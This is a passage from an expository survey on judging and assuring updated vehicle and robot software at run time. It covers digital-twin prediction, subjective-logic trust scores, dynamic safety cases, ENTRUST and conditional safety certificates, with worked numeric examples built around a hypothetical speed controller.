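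The most recent extended work is Cioroaica's 201-page doctoral thesis (2026), *Building Trust in Ecosystems and Ecosystem Components*. It shares its title with BIECO, the European project that funded the 2023 paper and that, according to Fraunhofer, ran from September 2020 to August 2023. The abstract describes over-the-air updates as the way components keep improving, and introduces new strategies for evaluating their behaviour in real time. The abstract mentions neither the trust assurance case nor any results. The thesis concentrates on systems that interact for the first time, which is much like the car's situation on its first morning with version 8.

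## How can a changed component be judged before it takes control?

Version 8 has no track record when it arrives and could build one only by driving the car. Lasaris lists a nearly identical case among its research problems, in which a vehicle downloads a black-box update during operation and has to decide whether to give it access to critical driving functions.

Predictive simulation is meant to judge such an update before it controls the car. The car runs an executable model of the new component, its digital twin, in a virtual copy of the current situation to check what the twin decides before the component can make any decisions. Cioroaica, Kuhn and Buhnova proposed the idea in *(Do Not) Trust in Ecosystems* in 2019. They and their colleagues have since adapted it to cooperating robots, cloud services and drones.

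### From the download to the first command

Version 8 arrives in a package with its twin, which is in effect the supplier's declaration of how version 8 will behave. In *Conceptual Framework for Adaptive Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems*, Halasz and Buhnova place a gatekeeper at this point to verify the digital signature, check the format of both files and scan them for harmful instructions.

The twin then needs a situation to act in, so the car supplies live data about the road, the weather, the traffic and its own condition, and the simulation runs ahead of the real world. At 80 km/h, the car covers 22 metres a second. To simulate the next five seconds in half a second, the twin has to run at ten times real time, and the car travels 11 metres before the result is ready. If the simulation has to cover 20 variants, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a slightly more slippery surface,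 it needs either 20 processors each running at that speed or one running at 200 times real time.

Next, the car checks the twin's decisions against its safety goals. Suppose the twin chooses 70 km/h for a wet bend where the sensors cover only 45 metres of road. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car would need about 47.5 metres to stop. This breaks the stopping limit, so version 8 does not get control on this bend. At 65 km/h, version 8 would pass because the car would need only about 42 metres. Unlike a runtime monitor, the twin reveals the problem while version 7 is still driving.

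Because version 8 may not drive like its twin, the car also monitors conformity by comparing the speeds that the real version 8 commands with those of the twin. This monitoring can start while version 7 is driving, with version 8 calculating speeds that the car does not carry out. However, version 7 still determines the car's position and speed, so engineers see version 8's responses only to situations that version 7 gets into. If version 7 enters every bend at 60 km/h, they don't learn what version 8 would do after entering one at 70. The monitoring therefore has to continue after version 8 takes over, with a fallback controller ready.

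Somebody also has to decide how large a difference counts as a deviation. Suppose that on one bend in a hundred, the twin's speed differs from version 8's by more than 3 km/h only because the twin is a simplified model. With a tolerance of 3 km/h, a driver who passes 50 bends on her way to work would have a false alarm about every second morning. A tolerance of 6 km/h might remove these alarms, but version 8 could then take every bend 5 km/h faster than its twin without triggering one, which is enough to turn a pass into a fail on the wet bend above.

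### Two robots and one load

The problem is harder when several machines have to react together. *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, 2022) considers two robots of different kinds carrying a load together when an obstacle approaches. A manoeuvre that is safe for one robot could pull the load away from the other.

Their framework has three phases. In the learning phase, each robot gathers data about its situation, selects the relevant models, and shares both. In the prediction phase, a simulator in the cloud runs the twins of both robots together and records how the robots would react. A safety evaluator passes this record on only if it satisfies the robots' safety claims and goals. In the reaction phase, the robots adjust their behaviour accordingly and keep each other informed.

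The physical robot makes the final decision, because the situation may have changed since the cloud finished its calculation. Every range of values that the cloud approves therefore comes with a minimum set of safe actions that the robot can trigger if an obstacle suddenly appears. The robots can also store an approved reaction and reuse it immediately in a similar situation. This saves time but depends on a good measure of similarity. For example, a wet bend with spilt diesel on it closely resembles an ordinary wet bend but is more slippery, so a reaction approved for the ordinary bend might be unsafe there.

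To make the simulation fast enough, Cioroaica and colleagues represent each piece of software by three simplified models, each of which covers one concern:

- The timing model represents when the software acts. It might reveal that one robot reacts after 50 milliseconds and the other after 300, so that at 1 metre per second one of them gets 25 centimetres ahead.
- The functional model represents what the software does. It might reveal that the two robots turn around different points.
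- The communication model represents the messages that the software exchanges. It might reveal that each robot waits for the other's confirmation before it moves.

Some faults appear only when these concerns interact. If a late message makes a robot calculate with an old position, the timing model shows a small delay and the functional model shows a correct calculation, so neither result looks dangerous. Cioroaica and colleagues list combining such specialised evidence as an open challenge. They were building the framework on a simulation platform that could already test how cooperating machines avoid static obstacles. They had planned a qualitative and then a quantitative feasibility study of the method, but the paper reports no results from either.

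### When the component departs from its twin

In the framework for robots, the monitor records events at the interface of a black-box component, especially decision events such as a command that tells another component to increase speed. The simulation produces an approved sequence of events, and the monitor compares the real sequence with it by the order, type and name of the events. This is not enough for a speed controller, because "increase speed" looks the same whether the new speed is 60 or 90 km/h. Engineers would have to include the value in the event.

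In *Predictive Simulation for Building Trust Within Service-Based Ecosystems*, Cioroaica, Daoudagh and Marchetti apply the idea to cloud services that connect to a car. Their twin is much simpler because it only has to specify which requests the service can handle and how it can respond. A testing tool sends the twin many generated requests. The twin's responses and evidence from development together yield rules for judging the real service.

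The real service can then differ from the prediction in two ways. It may carry out a sequence of requests that the simulation rejected, perhaps because the supplier has improved the service since making the twin or because somebody has planted a fault. A person has to investigate which of these happened. The service may also fail on a sequence that the simulation approved. An attacker may have flooded it with requests, but the cause may also be something other than an attack.

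Version 8 could do either. It might command 60 km/h past a school where its twin predicts 50, or it might send no command for the next bend because its processor is overloaded, although the twin predicts a speed. As with online learning, the monitor cannot distinguish an improvement from a fault, but here the supplier can avoid most false alarms by delivering a new twin with every new version.

### From observations to a trust score

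A single comparison shows whether version 8 matched its twin on one occasion. To use many comparisons and reports from other cars, the car has to combine them. Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova's *Trust Management Framework for Multi-Robot Systems* distinguishes direct trust, which comes from a robot's own experience, from indirect trust, which comes from reputation and the opinions of peers. It also includes context, such as how vulnerable the robot is and whether anyone could repair the damage. Within direct trust, it separates present from past experience, because a robot that looked only at a partner's good record might miss that the partner is misbehaving now.

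Reports from other robots can be false. Vojnar and colleagues point out that a robot can check a claim about the surroundings against its own observations, but cannot directly verify another robot's claim about its battery. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) shows how conformity monitoring could supply better evidence. One drone asks another for its digital twin, checks that the twin contains nothing harmful, and compares the other drone's flight with the twin. If the flight deviates, the first drone can report this to an authority, which can lower the other drone's reputation and watch it more closely.

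Subjective logic, a calculus developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, is a common way to turn such observations into numbers. It expresses an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. If *r* is the number of conforming runs, *s* the number of deviations and *W* the weight of the starting assumption, then:

- Belief: *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- Disbelief: *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
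- Uncertainty: *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- Expected trust: *E* = *b* + *a* × *u*

The base rate *a* is the trust a component gets before anyone has observed it. Suppose version 8 has matched its twin on 40 runs and deviated on one, and that the weight is 2 and the base rate is 0.5. The denominator is 40 + 1 + 2 = 43, so belief is 40/43 = 0.930, disbelief is 1/43 = 0.023 and uncertainty is 2/43 = 0.047. Expected trust is 0.930 + 0.5 × 0.047 = 0.953. The table compares this with other records, using the same weight and base rate.

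| Conforming runs | Deviations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.952 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 998 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The uncertainty column separates the two records with an expected trust of 0.5, which a single score cannot do.

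Lasaris names two further difficulties: a newcomer's starting score and the decay of trust when interactions are few. In subjective logic, the base rate sets the starting score and matters less as evidence accumulates. With a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, version 8 would start at 0.9 and reach 0.972 after the 41 runs, close to the 0.953 it reaches with a base rate of 0.5. Engineers can represent decay by reducing the old counts. If they halve both counts after a quiet winter, belief falls to 0.889 and uncertainty rises to 0.089, while disbelief hardly changes. This seems right, since the passage of time weakens the evidence but does not show that version 8 has become worse.

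### Why 0.953 is not a safety claim

An expected trust of 0.953 means that, under the method's assumptions, about 47 of the next 1,000 runs would deviate. If each run is a journey, the fleet of 50,000 cars making two journeys a day would have about 4,650 deviations a day. If every deviation were dangerous and the authority tolerated one dangerous failure in 100,000 journeys, version 8's failure rate would be more than 4,000 times the tolerated rate.

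Even 40 runs without a deviation would give an expected trust of only 0.976. Reaching 0.999 would take 998 such runs, and matching the authority's figure would take 99,998. A score based on a few dozen runs therefore cannot support a claim about rare failures, whichever formula produces it.

The score also measures how closely a component matches its twin, not how safe it is. A deviation of 4 km/h on an empty road counts as much as one that nearly kills somebody. If version 8 and its twin both take a bend too fast, the run counts as conforming and the score goes up. The formula also gives all runs equal weight, although 40 runs on a dry motorway provide almost no evidence of how a component handles wet bends under trees. The score can still help decide which components need more testing, or when to stop using one.

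### Required and actual trust

The car needs something to compare a score with before it can act on it. The EU research project CONNECT, which deals with trust in connected vehicles, compares an actual trust level, calculated from the available evidence, with the trust level required for the function in question. Engineers can work out the actual level, but setting the required level also involves a judgement about acceptable risk.

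One way to set the required level is to compare the harm done by two mistakes: false trust, where the car activates a faulty component, and false distrust, where it holds back a sound one. Suppose false trust in a speed controller does 1,000 times as much harm as false distrust. The car should then activate version 8 only if the odds that it is sound are better than 1,000 to 1. For a component that estimates the arrival time, false trust might do only twice as much harm, so odds better than 2 to 1 would be enough.

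These are odds that the component is sound, whereas 0.953 is the estimated probability that the next run will match the twin. A car maker that set the required level at 0.95 and activated version 8 because it had reached 0.953 would be comparing two different quantities. The decision would also depend on a single run, because if one of the 40 conforming runs had deviated, expected trust would be 0.930 and the car would reject version 8.

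False distrust can also be dangerous. If version 8 corrects a fault in version 7, every day of delay exposes people to the old fault. Mistaken rejections can also outnumber correct ones. Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of malicious updates and 99% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 updates, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones but rejects 999 sound ones, so about ten in eleven rejections are mistakes. Engineers may then override the detector, just as drivers may ignore a monitor that warns too often.

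### Opening functions one at a time

A car can give a changed component partial control. In *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems*, Halasz and Buhnova call for gradual safety mechanisms that can adapt to unpredicted situations. Their later conceptual framework grants permissions as a phone does, where an app may be able to use the camera but not the contacts. In the car, a trust score, rather than the user, determines the permissions, and the car can withdraw them at any time.

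The main example is a city that sends arriving cars a software agent to enforce its speed rules. Other cars have had poor experiences with the agent, so its reputation is 0.4, but it passes every simulated test, which scores 1.0. The average is 0.7, which gives the agent access to the positioning system and the speed limiter. As the agent continues to match its twin, the score rises to 0.85, which adds access to cruise control, and then to 0.9, which adds lane changing.

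The car then detects an obstacle ahead. The simulation predicts that the agent would stay in the lane to maintain the minimum speed, whereas the car's own collision avoidance would change lanes. The score drops to 0.8, the agent loses access to lane changing, and the car avoids the obstacle by itself. The agent can still limit the speed, which it does safely.

Halasz and Buhnova chose these numbers for illustration and leave open how to calculate the score. The plain average in their example would be a poor choice for a real car. After the initial 0.4 and 1.0, four more perfect inputs are enough to reach 0.9, even if nobody has found out why other cars had trouble with the agent. Each new input also changes the average less as inputs accumulate. After one input of 0.4 and 99 perfect ones, the average is 0.994, and a predicted collision that counts as 0 would lower it only to 0.984, so lane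 changing would remain open. A predicted collision should close the function directly, whatever the score.

In another example, one car on a motorway passes its neighbours an agent that lets them drive close together in a platoon. Cars that receive the agent later can take an earlier recipient's trust score into account and skip some of the tests it ran. This saves time, but if the earlier tests missed a fault, every car that relied on them misses it too. Their high trust scores then look like independent confirmation, although only one car did the full testing.

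Opening functions gradually would suit version 8. At first, the car might let it only lower the speed that version 7 chooses. After enough conforming journeys, version 8 might raise that speed by up to 5 km/h, and later it might drive alone. This would limit the damage from false trust but not eliminate it, because unnecessary braking on a motorway can cause a collision from behind. The car also has to choose carefully when to withdraw a function, since an agent that loses access halfway through a lane change may leave the car in a worse position than if it had finished. The conceptual framework is still untested, but Halasz and Buhnova planned to build a reference implementation and validate it with industrial partners.

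### What the drone studies tested

Studies of drones come closest to testing these ideas. Iqbal and colleagues (2023) build the twin of a delivery drone as a finite-state machine, a list of 23 states and the permitted moves between them. They derive its safety rules with systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding control actions that are missing, unwanted or badly timed. One rule requires the drone to stay at least 40 metres from other drones.

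When the twin detects an object, it may stop, follow a contingency plan or change lanes. If the real drone accelerates instead, it has departed from its declared behaviour, and a neighbouring drone can keep away from it, slow down or stop. An engineer can read the twin state by state, which is impossible with a neural network. The study only works through an example of two drones and reports no measurements, so it does not show how often the method would miss a dangerous drone or suspect a harmless one.

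The swarm model that Lasaris describes, which sorts drones into trusted and malicious ones, comes from *Trial by Twin* (Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi, 2025). The paper simulates the delivery system in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. The drones share their predicted and actual behaviour, and the twin includes each drone's sensor health and how central it is in the swarm's network. Machine-learning models estimate how well the drones coordinate, as an indicator of trust.

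According to Lasaris, support vector regression, a standard statistical learning method, estimated the coordination effectively, and two other standard methods helped with the classification. The summary shows that the approach runs in simulation, but it does not name the simulated attacks or give accuracy figures, so readers cannot judge how reliable the results are.

Even an excellent result would only partly apply to version 8. Coordination shows how well a drone fits in with the others, but a well-coordinated swarm can still fly into a power line. A system that classifies drones as trusted or malicious also has no category for a component that is faulty but not malicious, which is probably the most likely problem with an update from a reputable supplier.

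*TRIBES* (2026) describes a simulated drone swarm subjected to spoofing (false signals), jamming and Sybil attacks (one attacker posing as many drones). Its abstract reports that the twins detected compromised behaviour with high accuracy and few false alarms, but gives no figures for either. It also reports that, in the worst case, the drones reached agreement in about a third less time than with comparable decentralised systems. Faster agreement matters because the swarm has to accept a warning about a compromised drone in time to act on it.

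Simulation is a reasonable place to start, since attacking real drones in flight is expensive and can be dangerous. But it probably makes the twins look more accurate than they are, because a simulated drone and its twin both follow simplified physics and will usually agree more closely than a twin and a real drone in gusty wind. These studies also concern drones that misbehave or come under attack, rather than drones with replaced controllers. For version 8, researchers would need to replace a working controller with a new one, plant faults in some of the replacements, and count how many the twin reveals before the new controller takes over. They should compare the twin with a simple speed limit, because a twin that finds no more faults than the limit would not justify its cost.

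### Where prediction can fail

The method depends on how faithful the twin is, and it is often unclear what a twin is supposed to represent. Iqbal and Buhnova, in *Digital Twin Design for Autonomous Drones*, observe that digital twins of drones often lack a precise specification. Unless a supplier states which behaviour its twin reproduces and how accurately, there is little to check the twin against.

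Faithfulness also conflicts with speed. The most faithful twin of version 8 would be an exact copy, but as opaque as the original, and it might run too slowly to predict anything in time. A simple twin is fast and easier to understand, but it may leave out the detail that causes the accident. In the framework for cooperating robots, engineers choose the level of detail according to the available computing power and how closely the twin matches real behaviour. In a moving car, that choice will often depend mainly on computing power.

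This conflict is much weaker while the car is parked overnight. If an exact copy runs at ten times real time for eight hours, each processor can simulate 80 hours of driving. The car could therefore use the copy for a long check at night and a simpler twin for quick predictions on the road. However, the night check would have to rely on the forecast and recorded traffic, and the simpler twin would still need to be checked against the copy.

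The cloud provides more computing power but adds delay. In their paper on cloud services, Cioroaica and colleagues want the simulation to run in the vehicle and would use the cloud only where response time is not crucial and data privacy is not a concern. A car at 80 km/h travels 44 metres during a two-second connection gap, so it needs a rule for that gap, such as staying within the last approved speed range and slowing down if no new prediction arrives.

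More computing power does not help with situations that nobody thought to model. If the simulation leaves out spilt diesel, the twin may take the bend at an approved speed. Version 8 may then have a perfect trust score and still slide off the real road at the same speed. A wheel-slip sensor could detect the problem even if nobody had predicted it, though perhaps too late on a sharp bend. A component may also behave differently during testing, so a good result in simulation does not remove the need for protection on the road.

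## How can an assurance case stay valid while the system changes?

When version 8 replaces version 7, the car needs a revised safety case. Engineers could write it by hand if there were one update a year. They could hardly do so for monthly updates, and they could not do it at all for an adaptation controller that changes the configuration several times during a drive.

Revising a safety case is slow because its parts depend on each other. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change forces others in the requirements, argument and evidence, and criticizes standards for requiring such revisions with little advice on how to make them. *ACCESS* (2024) cites findings that engineers still trace the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which claim depends on which document. Several research groups therefore want software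 to do part of this work. Their designs differ in what engineers set before deployment, what software calculates during operation, and who accepts the result.

### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, with an example from aviation. The aim is to keep calculating how much confidence the case deserves, and to revise its reasoning before an accident makes that necessary. Habli's slides based on that work, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, show pages from a Boeing 757 handbook twice, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. An assessor who has seen only the printed pages does not know how crews use them.

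In a dynamic safety case, engineers identify where the case depends on something uncertain and link each of those places to a measurable variable. They monitor the variables, analyse whether the results still support the claims, and respond according to rules written in advance. Suppose the car's case relies on the brakes achieving a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, and the car measures only 4.2. One of Habli's example rules would remove every part of the argument that depends on the failed assumption, so the car would have no case for driving at its usual speeds in the rain. Another would require an engineer to urgently inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold.

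These rules mostly withdraw support from a claim, which software can do fairly safely. Writing a new argument is much harder to automate, and may be unwise to do often. In their slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) warn against frequent updates to arguments, on the grounds that an argument that needs changing after operation begins was never valid. This is good advice when the road turns out to differ from what engineers assumed. It applies less well when version 8 of the system replaces version 7, because the old argument may have been valid for version 7.

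Knowing which claim has failed also does not show how much more dangerous the system has become, and Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, criticise earlier approaches for leaving this implicit. They connect measurements to a risk model and illustrate the approach with an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and the danger is that the aircraft strays from the centreline and runs off the side of the runway. Several barriers are meant to prevent this, including a monitor, a backup controller and emergency braking. If the authority accepts one such departure in a million taxi operations, an airline cannot measure the rate directly within a reasonable time. Denney and Pai therefore also count failures of the individual barriers, such as how often the perception system fails to disengage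 when it should.

The aim is to detect what aviation experts call practical drift. An operator who needs aircraft to clear the runway sooner might tolerate slightly larger deviations from the centreline. Nothing goes wrong, so the operator relaxes something else, and the safety margin keeps shrinking. A supplier could do the same by letting each new version of the speed controller brake a little later. If confidence in the assurance case rose simply because no accident had happened, the case would appear to justify every step. The numbers in the taxiing example are illustrative, and the tool support was still preliminary in 2024.

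### ENTRUST, stage by stage

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, by Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, goes further and lets the adaptation controller complete the case itself. Their method, ENTRUST, has five stages before the system starts to adapt and two that repeat during operation. They demonstrate it on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the ocean, such as its salinity. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. It has to meet four requirements:

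- R1: The vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- R2: The sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- R3: Among the configurations that meet R1 and R2, the vehicle uses the one with the lowest cost, *w*₁*E* + *w*₂/*s*, where *E* is the sensors' energy use over 10 metres, *s* is the speed, and the weights express how much saving energy and saving time matter.
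- R4: If the controller finds no such configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the vehicle stops.

Engineers first model the controller as four connected state machines with clocks, one for each function of the adaptation loop. They model each sensor as a Markov chain, a set of states with rates or probabilities for moving between them. The sensor models are incomplete because nobody knows beforehand how fast a sensor will be working at a given moment of the mission.

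In the second stage, a program called UPPAAL checks every state the controller model can reach. It verifies nine general properties, for example that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes. It also verifies R4, which does not depend on the sensor rates. Each general property took less than 12 minutes to verify.

The third stage produces a partial assurance case. The claim about R4 already has its evidence, while the claims about R1 to R3 have placeholders. Engineers then assemble the controller, which runs the verified models directly and so avoids the errors that translating them into code could introduce. Finally, they deploy the vehicle with its speed at zero and its sensors off, so it starts in a safe configuration.

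During the mission, sensors 1, 2 and 3 can take 5, 4 and 4 measurements per second respectively. The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 drops from 4 measurements per second to 1. The vehicle covers ten metres in 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors now take only about 18 measurements in that distance, which would be too few even if all were accurate. Calinescu and colleagues put the number of accurate measurements at 13.

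The controller enters the new rate in the sensor model. A second program, PRISM, then calculates the results for 147 configurations, which combine seven selections of sensors with 21 speeds. The controller discards those that violate R1 or R2 and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy and time, where energy has a weight of 1 and time a weight of 200. The chosen configuration uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. Sensor 1 needs more energy per measurement than sensor 3 but is faster. The controller switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off, and only then adjusts the speed. Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, so the vehicle did not have to stop.

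In the last stage, the controller puts PRISM's results into the placeholders and stores the completed case, which auditors can read later. In a supervised system, an operator can also approve major changes before they happen, but nobody could read a case within the vehicle's 2 seconds. In practice, engineers accept the models and the template in advance, and the controller accepts each configuration.

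In every simulated scenario, the ENTRUST controller found a suitable configuration if one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. Calinescu and colleagues also applied the method to a currency trading system that chooses between web services, which suggests it isn't limited to vehicles. But checking time grows exponentially with system size, so this version suits systems with up to a few hundred configurations.

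### What the run-time proof takes for granted

PRISM proves that a configuration meets the requirements in the model, but the proof applies to the real vehicle only if certain assumptions hold, and the proof cannot establish those.

One assumption is that the formulas express what people wanted. R1 requires at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres, but the formula that PRISM checks only requires an average of at least 20, so many individual stretches can fall short. The cost function makes this more likely by favouring high speeds. Active sensors with power *P* use 10*P*/*s* joules over 10 metres at speed *s*, so with these weights the total cost is (10*P* + 200)/*s* plus a fixed amount for switching. For any set of sensors, a higher speed lowers the cost. The controller therefore chooses the highest speed on its list that still satisfies R1, which leaves little margin by design. If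 the sensors are slightly less accurate at 3.2 metres per second than the model assumes, the vehicle may violate R1 even though its assurance case contains a correct proof that the model satisfies it.

The controller must also detect changes that could invalidate the assurance case. The example controller handles only one sensor signal, a new measurement rate. A sensor covered in algae might still deliver four readings per second, all of them wrong. Because the rate has not changed, the controller would not start a new analysis, and the assurance case would stay the same. The combined model also only runs the three sensor models side by side, so it leaves out anything that could disturb several sensors together, such as a faulty power supply.

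ENTRUST assumes that the vehicle works correctly and, as Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge, that the requirements are valid and complete. R1 to R4 do not mention collisions, for example, so collisions need separate assurance work.

For the car, ENTRUST could choose between motorway and town configurations, or lower the top speed when a radar degrades. It is less suited to version 8. ENTRUST can fill a gap in a model when the system can measure the missing value quickly, as with a sensor's rate. For version 8, the missing value is how often it commands a dangerous speed. If that happens once in 100,000 journeys, no car can measure the frequency before the morning. The controller could put the supplier's estimate into the model and obtain a proof within a second, but the proof would be no more reliable than the estimate.

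### Contracts between components

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp addressed the problem for systems that first connect to each other during operation. Their conditional safety certificates are contracts that engineers write for each component during development. Each certificate lists the component's guarantees and the demands that other components or the surroundings must satisfy for each guarantee to hold. When components connect, software checks whether the demands are met and works out which guarantees the whole system can give.

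The motive is partly economic. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that established static methods would force engineers to make worst-case assumptions so strict that autonomous systems could not be developed at a reasonable cost. A car whose safety case always assumed rain and dusk would drive slowly even on a sunny motorway. Conditional certificates allow it to drive faster when conditions are good enough.

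This example uses two components and invented figures. As before, the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

| Component | Guarantee | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Camera unit | Detects obstacles at 120 metres | Clean lens, daylight, no rain |
| Camera unit | Detects obstacles at 70 metres | Clean lens |
| Version 8 | Stays within the stopping limit up to 110 km/h | Obstacle detection at 110 metres or more |
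| Version 8 | Stays within the stopping limit up to 80 km/h | Obstacle detection at 65 metres or more |

On a clear day, the camera unit guarantees 120 metres, so version 8 may drive at up to 110 km/h. When it starts to rain, the unit guarantees only 70 metres, which meets the demand for 80 km/h but not for 110, so the car slows down. If the lens gets dirty, the unit guarantees nothing, so the contracts for version 8 guarantee nothing either, and the fallback controller takes over.

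This is much simpler than running PRISM in the car, and an assessor can read the whole contract. A supplier could deliver version 8 with a new certificate, and the car would only have to match it against the certificates of its other components. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* develops a related idea, in which engineers divide the safety case into modules and software rechecks the original assumptions after the system reconfigures itself.

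Contracts work only if their terms mean the same thing on both sides. "Detects obstacles at 70 metres" could mean cars in 99.99% of cases or cyclists in dark clothing in 95%, and a program that compares 70 with 65 won't detect the difference. The matching also covers only written demands, so a certificate with no demand about the map gives no protection against an outdated map. The certificates determine when a guarantee applies, but the evidence for the guarantee must come from elsewhere.

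### Finding what an update has invalidated

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review which found that safety case maintenance is largely manual, costly and prone to errors. The review also found that methods for tracing the impact of a change tend to overestimate it, so engineers repeat work unnecessarily.

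Their framework has phases for design, operation and later evolution. During design, engineers label the claims in a GSN diagram. A label may give the monitor that checks a claim, the minimum confidence required, or the estimated work needed to produce the evidence again. During operation, monitors reopen a claim when an assumption fails or confidence drops too low. After an update, tools are meant to sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence according to the work required and its importance for safety, with software repeating the easy checks and people handling the difficult ones.

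The last phase is inspired by ReASSURE, a method that Murphy, Carwehl and colleagues published in 2025 for self-adaptive systems that change after deployment. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, it identifies the parts of a case that an update or a persistent alarm affects, and uses cost labels to decide which evidence to renew first.

Such an analysis of the car's small safety case would reopen the claims about correct and faulty sensor data, because their evidence comes from version 7. The check for icy roads would remain valid, since the thermometer and the monitor are the same. The handover to the driver would be uncertain, because the car may be going faster under version 8 when the handover begins. The analysis would save a lot of work, but it only follows existing links, so engineers would still have to repeat the hazard analysis to find new hazards.

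A car maker also has to deal with variants. Twenty optional features that customers can combine freely give more than a million different cars. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy and Viger (2025) therefore build a single assurance case for a whole product line and analyse which variants a change affects. They demonstrate their tool on a product line of medical devices. A similar analysis could show that version 8 needs new evidence only in cars with the older brakes.

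So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase of their framework. Their case study is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. Software called the safety wrapper sits between the robot's navigation and its motors. At a warning level of radiation, the wrapper slows the robot, and at a critical level it halts the robot and ignores commands from the operator. One verification tool examined all 209 states of the wrapper's model and confirmed that the wrapper can never get stuck and always behaves predictably. Another tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

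A plugin then writes the assurance argument as a GSN diagram with one claim for each property. Whenever an engineer changes the list of properties and saves it, the plugin reruns PRISM and regenerates the diagram. This prevents copying errors and saves time. However, the researchers inserted the labels by hand, and the monitors and the impact analysis are future work. The robot's model also contains no learned component.

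The published list of properties also shows what automatic regeneration can miss. One property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode, but its formula requires every mission to reach, at some point, a state with both warning-level radiation and the slow mode. In the model, about 8% of readings are at warning level and a complete mission has four moves, so roughly seven missions in ten never encounter such radiation. The formula would be false even for a perfect wrapper, though the failed check would at least signal a problem. If a formula were too weak instead, it could be true even for a faulty wrapper, and the plugin would add it to the argument as evidence each time it ran.

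### Updating confidence in a learned component

These designs barely cover neural networks that gradually get worse at their task, for instance because road works look different from those in the training data. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, address this problem for a network that detects traffic cones. They use subjective logic, described in the previous section, to assign belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each claim in the safety argument, and they update these values while the car drives.

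In their tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it performs well enough, before they add uncertainty for doubts about the data. During operation, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

Adding the new frames to the old counts would make the case very slow to react. If three of ten new frames were violations, belief would fall only from 0.956 to 0.955, too small a change to notice. Herd and Heinemann add a penalty to prevent this. The ten frames on their own give a disbelief of 3/12, or 0.25. If the penalty is a simple proportion, it turns a quarter of the belief in the claim into disbelief, so belief drops to about 0.72 at once. It then recovers slowly as frames without violations accumulate. They chose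 this over the standard statistical update because a late warning does more harm in a safety argument than an exaggerated one.

In Herd and Heinemann's simulated road works, belief dropped when the network missed partly hidden cones, then slowly recovered. A short night drive left much of the uncertainty in place because it provided too little data. They expect fleet operators and safety managers to respond to such drops, for example by adding human oversight or blocking certain situations, while regulators would probably prefer periodic summaries. Herd and Heinemann also suggest acting only on drops that persist, so that the system does not keep switching back and forth.

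The method would be harder to use in a real car. In the simulator, the position of every cone is known, so the monitor can count the cones that the network misses. On the road, the monitor would need another source for these positions, such as a second sensor, which has errors of its own. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent. At 30 frames per second, a group of ten frames lasts a third of a second, so the next group will usually show the same cones in the same light. A minute in a traffic jam beside one clearly visible cone could therefore raise confidence as much as a minute of varied driving. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax the independence assumption.

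More recent proposals mostly set out what is still missing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that engineers link each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid. It also proposes treating human interventions as evidence, so that each time a driver took over from version 8, the car maker would learn something about that version's limits. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which concerns AI agents whose models, instructions and tools keep changing, adds that assurance cases need to allow for attackers. This is sensible for any automatic scheme, because someone who knows how the car updates its confidence could try to feed it harmless data until it trusts a manipulated component.

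There is little experience with these methods outside simulations. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, about robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. In the neighbouring field of machine learning operations, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and similarly found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic settings.

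### Who is left to object?

In most of these designs, people do their reading before deployment, or after something has gone wrong.

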